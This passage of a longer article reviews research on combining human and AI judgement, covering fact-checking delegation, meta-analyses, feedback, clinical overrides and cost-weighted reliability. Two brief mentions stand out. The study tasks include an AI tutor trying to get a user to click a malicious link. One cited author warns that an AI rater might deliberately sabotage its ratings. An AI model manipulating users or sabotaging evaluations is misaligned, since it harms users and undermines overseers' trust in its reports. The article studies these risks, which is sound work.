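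The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences. Online workers without help were right 75.1% of the time individually, and their majority vote was right on 80.6%. But people did better on the sentences where the AI was unsure. The researchers accepted the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and used the majority vote of unaided people for the rest. This sent 280 sentences, or 15%, to people, who were right on 71.3% of them, compared with 60.5% for the AI. The improvement over using the AI alone is:

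gain = share of cases sent to people × (people's accuracy − AI's accuracy on those cases)

Overall accuracy rose by 0.146 × 10.8, or 1.6 percentage points, to 89.3%. The true gain may be slightly smaller, because the researchers chose the 62% cutoff using the same sentences they used to measure the gain.

So far, this is delegation, like the proposals to divide X-rays between radiologists and AI. It becomes a follow-or-adjust design when the people who rate the doubtful cases can also see the AI's work.

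### Evidence without a verdict

On the 280 doubtful sentences, the AI was less accurate than the raters it would be helping, so its help could easily have made them less accurate. Jain and colleagues compared nine ways of showing raters the AI's work, each with a separate group, and gave a tenth group no help. The table shows individual accuracy for three of these groups. The 45% is calculated from the other figures in its row.

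| What raters saw | AI's verdict was right | AI's verdict was wrong | All 280 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and selected quotes | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus the AI's reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

Search results with selected quotes were the only form of help that clearly raised overall accuracy. Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts did even better when the AI was right but much worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. Adding the AI's confidence didn't fix this over-reliance. A verdict with only a confidence score also led to over-reliance, but the evidence that a verdict alone caused harm was weaker.

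Raters who saw only search results and quotes disagreed with 21% of the AI's correct verdicts and 64% of its wrong ones. Showing raters the AI's reasoning and verdicts lowered both rates by roughly a third, to 14% and about 45%. Raters therefore deferred to the AI more without getting better at choosing when to do so.

The quotes may have helped because they can be accurate and relevant even when the AI draws the wrong conclusion from them. Raters also had to reach a conclusion themselves. Search results without selected quotes made little difference (68.7%), as did a debate display that showed the AI's case for each verdict side by side (64.9%). The debate display had twice as much text as any other, so raters may have stopped reading.

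The researchers then collected enough ratings from people who saw the quotes to take a majority vote. Individually, these raters were right on 75.1% of the doubtful sentences, and their majority vote was right on 84.5%. Combining their votes with the AI's confident verdicts raised accuracy on the full set to 91.3%.

| Who rated the sentences | Accuracy on all 1,918 |
|---|---|
| Unaided people, individually | 75.1% |
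| Unaided people, majority vote | 80.6% |
| AI alone | 87.7% |
| AI, with unaided people on doubtful cases | 89.3% |
| AI, with people who saw quotes on doubtful cases | 91.3% |

The quotes probably don't explain the whole difference between the last two rows, because the final group could include people who had already practised the task in earlier rounds. In a later round, practised raters without help were right on 74.1% of the doubtful sentences, almost the same as the group with quotes. Combining their votes with the AI's verdicts gave an accuracy of 90.3%, and showing quotes to similarly practised raters gave 90.5%. By then, showing the AI's full output, including its confidence, lowered accuracy on the doubtful sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%.

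Offering raters a bonus for accuracy didn't prevent over-reliance either. Jain and colleagues offered to double some raters' pay if at least 80% of their ratings were right. Those who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still did much worse than unaided raters when the AI was wrong.

### What copying costs

A developer who asks people about doubtful cases already has the AI's answer. A person who copies it adds nothing, even when it is right. Suppose raters copy the AI in a random share of these cases and judge the rest as they would alone. The gain becomes:

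gain = share sent to people × (1 − share copied) × (people's unaided accuracy − AI's accuracy)

In the fact-checking study, the gain would fall from 1.6 points to 0.8 if raters copied half of the AI's verdicts. If they copied all of them, the developer would pay for 280 sets of human ratings that only repeated the AI's verdicts.

Copying also weakens majority voting, which works because people make different mistakes. If five raters copy the same wrong verdict, the vote can't correct it, and a developer could mistake their agreement for five independent confirmations. Training on those ratings would reward the model for the error, and using them to measure the model's accuracy would hide the error.

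### A test on a wider range of tasks

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested whether the fact-checking result would hold more widely in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*. They collected 1,886 questions from nine sources, covering expert knowledge, factual search, long texts, reasoning puzzles and the detection of deceptive AI behaviour. They left one source out of the main analysis because the AI, a small 2025 model called GPT-5-mini, got almost every question from it right. The 420 raters were online workers, not subject experts.

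On the 952 test questions, the AI scored 68.9% and the majority vote of unaided people scored 49.9%. The best combination based on confidence scored 69.3%, a gain of 0.4 points over the AI, or about four questions. The study was far too small to distinguish that gain from zero.

People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so a system that always chose the correct answer when either had it would have scored about 78%. The AI's confidence was a poor guide to which questions these were. On the deception tasks, it was no better than chance at separating the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. The combination did better on the factual search questions, where it raised accuracy from 86.7% to 88.3%. This 1.6-point gain matches the one in the DeepMind study, but it amounts to only three questions.

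To test AI assistance, Xu and colleagues selected the questions on which the AI was least confident: the bottom 20% from BIG-Bench, a collection of varied reasoning tasks, and the bottom 10% from each other source. This produced 191 questions, of which they used 122 for testing. They tried two kinds of assistance:

- **Top-2 assistance:** raters saw the AI's two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each.
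- **Subtask delegation:** the AI split the question into smaller ones and answered those. People supplied answers wherever its confidence was below 80%, and the AI combined everything into a final answer.

| Individual accuracy | AI was right (46 questions) | AI was wrong (76 questions) | All 122 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided people | 43.5% | 19.3% | 28.4% |
| Top-2 assistance | 60.9% | 24.6% | 38.3% |
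| Subtask delegation | 35.8% | 20.5% | 26.3% |

Top-2 assistance raised accuracy by 17.4 points where the AI was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the smaller gain could be due to chance. Xu and colleagues interpret this as over-reliance, and report that when the AI was wrong, raters adopted its suggestion 61% of the time. The evidence for over-reliance is weaker than in the DeepMind study, because the assistance didn't push accuracy below the unaided level. The researchers also didn't test whether the two gains differed.

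Even so, about two thirds of the overall improvement came from questions the AI had already answered correctly. The AI alone scored 37.7% on the 122 questions and people with its help scored 38.3%, so they added almost nothing.

Subtask delegation worked best on questions that required looking up several separate facts. On the 20 factual search questions, it got 55% right by majority vote, compared with 45% for unaided people and 30% for the AI. But it got none of the 17 deception questions right. In one of them, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. The AI split this question into ten subtasks on topics such as weeds and groundcover, and none involved checking whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. People who see only the parts of a problem that an AI selects may have no chance to correct its most important mistake.

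### Whether people will still add something

One reason to keep asking people is that AI systems increasingly make the same mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found the same pattern, and more overlap between models from the same developer. An AI checker may therefore miss the errors it is meant to catch, so a person who is less accurate overall could still be useful.

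Xu and colleagues found signs that people and an AI checker catch different problems in conversations where an AI assistant might have a hidden goal. People caught social manipulation that the checker missed, such as steering a user into finding a researcher's email address, while the checker caught technical threats that people missed, such as suspicious links presented as educational resources. Sending each kind of case to the better judge could help, but someone would first have to recognise which kind it was.

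Jain and colleagues add that a capable AI rater might deliberately sabotage its ratings, so developers shouldn't rely on it completely without better ways to monitor it. They also argue that people are right by definition about their own preferences, which change over time and can't be reliably predicted by an AI in completely new situations. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) likewise treats expert ratings as the standard for judgments that involve values, such as safety assessments. People's authority over their own preferences is a good reason to ask them what they want, but a weaker reason to have them check every answer. Their quick ratings can also misrepresent their preferences, for instance if they favour long or flattering answers they would reject after more thought.

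The formula for the gain gives one reason not to rely on human ratings. As an AI improves, people do better than it on fewer cases, and those cases may be harder to find. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky estimated, as described earlier, that people would add less than half a point to the fact-checking accuracy of a leading model from mid-2026. Better assistance may not reverse this trend. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Engels and co-authors in which every oversight method tested became less successful as the supervised system grew stronger.

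AI judges may also make better use of the same assistance than people do. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 after two AIs had argued opposite sides. The debates raised their accuracy to 70.1%, but AI judges instructed to imitate people with particular backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5%.

The newest evidence is more encouraging about people's ability to learn from AI. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people chose between two statements about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments. Reading a debate between two AIs raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Questioning a single AI that argued for one answer didn't help. The study also tested AI models as judges. Most of them gained little from debates, and some became less accurate.

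However, 57.6% is not far above the 50% from guessing. The researchers had also balanced the groups so that about half the people started with a false belief about the topic, which left plenty to correct. The commercial AI models that judged without an assigned belief scored between 79% and 96% after the debates. People learned more from the debates but were still much less accurate.

Jain and colleagues expect people to stay involved even if AI raters take over routine rating, because someone has to write the rules and test how well the raters apply them. Testing will also get harder, because it requires correct answers from experts, and once an AI is better than the experts, a disagreement between them no longer shows which one made the mistake.

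## What the pooled experiments show

No single experiment can show how often people and AI together do better than either would alone, because judges, radiologists and fact-checkers do such different work. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis, which puts the results of many experiments on one scale and averages them. It pooled 106 experiments from papers that appeared between January 2020 and June 2023, before any current model existed. Most of the experiments used older kinds of AI that don't generate text or images.

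To qualify, a paper had to measure how well people and the AI each did alone and how well they did together. Of 5,126 papers, 74 qualified. Many experiments tested several versions of a design, so the papers produced 370 comparisons in all. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, so the meta-analysis largely covers follow-or-adjust designs.

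### Better than people alone, worse than the better party

The common scale is Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, slightly corrected for small samples. If scores on a test have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of 0.5 means the two averages differ by five points.

On average, the experiments showed augmentation: people with AI did better than people alone, with an average g of 0.64. On the test in the example, that is a gain of 6.4 points, enough to lift an average person above about 74% of unaided people. The experiments did not show complementarity on average, because people with AI did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, with an average g of −0.23, or 2.3 points lower on the same test.

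No single experiment or paper accounts for the loss, since the average stayed between −0.28 and −0.19 when Vaccaro and colleagues left out each one in turn. They found no sign that journals had favoured positive results in this comparison, but they did find signs of it in the comparison with people alone, so the 0.64 may be too high. Results also varied far more than chance would explain, which makes the average a poor guide to any particular system.

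| Experiments | g against the better party | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Decision tasks (choosing from set options) | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creation tasks (open-ended answers) | +0.19 | −0.09 to +0.48 |
| Human better alone | +0.46 | +0.28 to +0.66 |
| AI better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

Matching the more accurate of the person and the AI is a demanding standard. Someone who sides with the AI at random will score between their own accuracy and the AI's, and so below the better of the two. Researchers also know which party was better only after measuring both. When the two are close, the one with the higher score may have been partly lucky, which makes the standard slightly too high.

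### Why it matters who is better alone

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the last two rows of the table with an experiment that used the same interface and participant pool for different tasks. The AI was right 73% of the time on both tasks below.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

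Overriding the AI improved accuracy only if people corrected its wrong advice at more than 2.7 times the rate at which they replaced its right advice with a wrong answer. This threshold was the same in both tasks because it depends only on the AI's accuracy, which did not differ between them. On the bird images, people must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors per 100 images. On the hotel reviews, they changed four more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

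Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves. That is plausible, but the pattern could appear even if people's rates of switching to the AI's answer stayed the same. Suppose a woman is right 70% of the time alone. She switches to the AI's answer half the time when she is wrong and the AI is right, and a fifth of the time when she is right and the AI is wrong. If her mistakes are unrelated to the AI's, the two together are more accurate than either alone as long as the AI's accuracy is between about 48% and 79%. She can therefore gain from an AI that is 20 points less accurate than she is, but if the AI is 10 points more accurate, it does better without her.

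The difference between decision and creation tasks is harder to interpret. Only 34 of the comparisons involved creation, and their average gain could be due to chance, although the gap between the two kinds of task probably isn't. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work mixes parts that need human insight with routine parts that an AI can fill in. An artist might have the idea for a picture and leave the details to the AI. But in most decision tasks, the person and the AI each made a complete decision. The researchers think the results might have been better if the AI had done only the parts it was clearly better at.

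Only three of the experiments assigned different parts of a task to the person and the AI in advance. Their average was +0.22, but it comes from four comparisons, which are too few to make it reliable.

### The same pattern with generative AI

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the earlier analysis for generative AI. AI agents update it by searching for new papers, extracting the numbers and rerunning the analysis. The October 2026 run covers 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis.

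People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but worse than whichever of the two, people or AI, did better alone (g = −0.35). This loss looks larger than the earlier estimate of −0.23, but the margins of error overlap too much to say that it has grown. The −0.35 estimate also rests on only 171 comparisons, because most of the experiments never measured how the AI performed alone. More than nine tenths of the evidence therefore can't show whether keeping a person in the process improved on the AI.

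The AI outperformed people mainly in decision tasks, while the two were about equally good at creation tasks. This suggests that the earlier difference between the two kinds of task may partly reflect how well people and AI each performed alone.

Designs that divided the work did better on both comparisons. Explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone, but made no detectable difference in the earlier analysis. They may only have made people agree more often with a better AI, so this result doesn't show that explanations help people spot errors. Vaccaro and colleagues also warn that they looked at each feature separately, so a design's apparent benefit could come from something else about the experiments that used it.

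The agents may have misread some papers. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage themselves and had an AI from a different model family check more. The analysis also includes only peer-reviewed papers, so it will always lag behind the newest models.

### Whether people had a chance to learn

The participants in these experiments may have used the AI badly because nobody told them when it was wrong. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human—AI synergy* by re-examining the 74 papers in the first meta-analysis. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases with no practice, and participants never learned the right answers.

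Two researchers independently coded whether each of the 370 comparisons included outcome feedback, which means telling participants the right answer. Only 10 of the 74 papers gave feedback, nearly always after every case, and they supplied 98 of the comparisons. Vaccaro and colleagues had already recorded whether the AI explained its advice.

| g against the better party | No feedback | Feedback |
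|---|---|---|
| All comparisons | −0.17 | +0.12 |
| Comparisons with explanations | −0.31 | +0.30 |

Across all comparisons, the evidence that feedback mattered was weak. It was much stronger when the AI also gave explanations, with the data about 21 times more likely if feedback made a difference than if it didn't. Explanations alone were associated with a clear loss, and feedback alone had no detectable effect. The two together were associated with a gain of 0.30, but this estimate comes from only 24 comparisons, and the true figure could be zero or slightly negative.

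Berger and colleagues propose that an explanation helps people notice the relevant features of a case, and that people then learn from feedback when those features mean the AI is right. Without feedback, persuasive explanations of right and wrong answers look much alike.

This theory is reasonable, but the comparison can't establish it. No experiment in the set randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so the papers with feedback may differ from the rest in other ways. More than a third of the comparisons with feedback come from the experiments by Bansal and colleagues, where the AI was about as accurate as people. A person using AI can most easily outperform both the person alone and the AI alone when the two are similarly accurate, so that similarity, rather than feedback, could explain the better results. Explanations also brought no detectable gain in overall accuracy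 in those experiments, even though participants received feedback.

Berger and colleagues tried to rule out such alternatives by adding each factor from the original meta-analysis to their model. The effect of feedback kept the same direction in all 12 versions, but with only ten papers, this check can't separate several differences at once. They also looked at three experiments that recorded every decision. Participants learned to follow a better AI more closely over time only when they had useful signals about which cases to trust it on.

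The published version has a more cautious title, *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2026), and states that the results are correlational. It adds that feedback helps less when it is late or unreliable. That would limit its use in settings such as bail and child protection, where people often never learn the right answer.

### Accepting advice and rejecting it

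Campagner and colleagues, who analysed seven clinical datasets, help to explain why it matters so much whether the clinicians or the AI are more accurate alone. They give two conditions for clinicians using the AI to be more accurate than either alone, and prove that only one needs checking when it is clear which is more accurate, provided that clinicians never change an answer they share with the AI. If the AI is more accurate, the clinicians' overrides must be right more often than wrong. If the clinicians are more accurate, their switches to the AI's answer must be right more often than wrong.

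The clinicians passed the test for switches in all seven datasets and failed the test for overrides only in the four where the AI was more accurate. When the AI is more accurate, accepting its advice usually improves a person's decisions even if they do it carelessly, but overriding it helps only if they choose well when to do so.

In practice, clinicians do sometimes change an answer that the AI agrees with. Campagner and colleagues extend their result to allow for this, and it leads to a simple count of the gain over the clinician alone:

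gain = (right switches to the AI − wrong switches to the AI) + (shared errors fixed − shared right answers abandoned)

In the ulcerative colitis study, the net gain was (174 − 141) + (52 − 15), or 70 more right answers in 4,336 decisions. More than half of that gain came from cases where the AI agreed with the clinician's mistake and the clinician corrected it anyway. A second look at the same video could have produced those corrections without any AI, so the gain is weaker evidence for AI assistance than the headline accuracy suggests.

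The spinal X-ray study is more convincing. When clinicians had given the same answer as the AI, they abandoned 16 right answers and corrected only 10 wrong ones. They still gained 27 right answers overall in 288 decisions, because they switched to the AI's answer correctly 38 times and wrongly only 5 times.

The ulcerative colitis data also show that a clinician and an AI together can do better than either alone without "appropriate reliance" in the usual sense. When the clinicians were wrong and the AI was right, the clinicians kept their wrong answer 66% of the time. They made up for this by rejecting most of the AI's wrong advice.

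### Different information and different abilities

*Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration* reports two experiments that directly varied how much the person and the AI could offer each other. Pooled results can't isolate the effect of that difference, because the experiments being pooled differ in so many other ways.

In the first experiment, 101 people estimated the prices of 15 American houses, saw an AI's estimate and then gave a final estimate. Everyone had each house's address, size and number of rooms, the same information the AI used. About half the participants could also see a photograph of the house.

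| Average error | Without the photograph | With the photograph |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | $251,282 | $200,510 |
| AI alone | $163,080 | $163,080 |
| Together | $160,095 | $148,009 |

Only the people with the photograph made final estimates that clearly beat the AI's, even though the estimates they made on their own were still much worse than the AI's on average. A more accurate AI therefore doesn't rule out complementarity if the person has information the AI lacks.

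The researchers also calculated how far the AI's average error would fall if someone always picked the better of the two estimates for each house. The photograph raised this possible reduction from $42,995 to $61,970. People who saw the photograph also achieved more of it, 45% compared with 34%. In both groups, though, people lost roughly $12,000 of their gain by making other estimates worse than the AI's.

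The second experiment varied what the AI was good at. Its 144 participants sorted 15 distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as dogs and airplanes, with advice from one of two AIs. The researchers had trained one AI in the ordinary way and the other to do well on images that people find hard. Each AI was wrong on 4 of the 15 images.

| Share of images wrong | Ordinary AI | Complementary AI |
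|---|---|---|
| People alone | 30.0% | 29.5% |
| AI alone | 26.7% | 26.7% |
| Together | 24.7% | 14.6% |
| If someone always picked the better answer | 20.3% | 1.9% |

The ordinary AI mostly failed on images that people also got wrong, so people could correct few of its errors. With the complementary AI, pairs made 41% fewer errors than with the ordinary one. Both AIs were equally accurate on these images, so the difference came from which images each AI got wrong.

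Training an AI to suit people made it less accurate. The complementary AI was wrong on 34% of the full set of test images, compared with 27% for the ordinary one. The researchers chose 15 images on which the two scored the same but made different errors. This choice isolates the effect of ability, but it probably exaggerates what a hospital or company would gain by replacing its most accurate model with a complementary one.

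### What complementarity leaves out

All of these results measure the average performance of pairs, which may be the wrong goal. Suppose an AI makes 20 errors in 1,000 cases, and two of them are disasters that each do 100 times as much harm as an ordinary error. Counting an ordinary error as 1, the total harm is 218. If a person working with the AI makes 25 errors but only one is a disaster, the total is 124. The pair is less accurate but does much less harm. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that people may be worth keeping for this reason.

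*Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* makes a broader objection. Complementarity is a relative standard, so a pair that performs badly can still meet it by doing slightly better than either party alone. A person working with a perfect AI can never meet it, even if they sensibly accept every answer. Measuring it also requires knowing the right answers, so a doctor can't use it to decide whether to override the AI for the current patient. Past success may not last if a developer updates the model or the patients change.

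In the paper, three philosophers propose treating complementarity as one piece of evidence about whether a process is reliable. They start from computational reliabilism, a theory that a patient is justified in accepting a result if the process behind it usually gives adequate results. Evidence for the process includes a record of the person and AI together doing better than either alone, tests under the conditions in which people will use it, and an institution that trains its staff, tracks errors and rechecks the system after each update.

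In one example, an expert and a program in a forensic laboratory compare voices on recordings. The two usually agree, and combining them adds little accuracy. Every extra check takes the expert's time and has to be defended under cross-examination. The laboratory can be highly reliable without trying to make the pair better than the expert alone.

To account for cost, they subtract it from the gain:

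net gain = (error of the better party − error of the pair) − λ × cost

Here λ (lambda) is the smallest improvement that an institution would accept for each extra unit of time or other resources. If a pair cuts the error rate from 20% to 16% and needs five extra minutes per case, it gains 0.8 percentage points per minute. A hospital should keep the arrangement if its λ is half a point per minute, but not if it is a full point. The philosophers want institutions to publish and defend their choice of λ because it determines whether an arrangement is worth keeping.

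However, the measure applies only to human-AI pairs that have already outperformed both the human and the AI alone, so a hospital can't use it if its doctors perform slightly worse than the AI but catch the AI's most dangerous mistakes. The wider framework can account for those doctors, but it sets no fixed weights for the different kinds of evidence, so two hospitals could reach opposite conclusions from the same record. The philosophers advise regulators to require monitoring, incident reports and fresh tests after updates instead of making complementarity a legal requirement.
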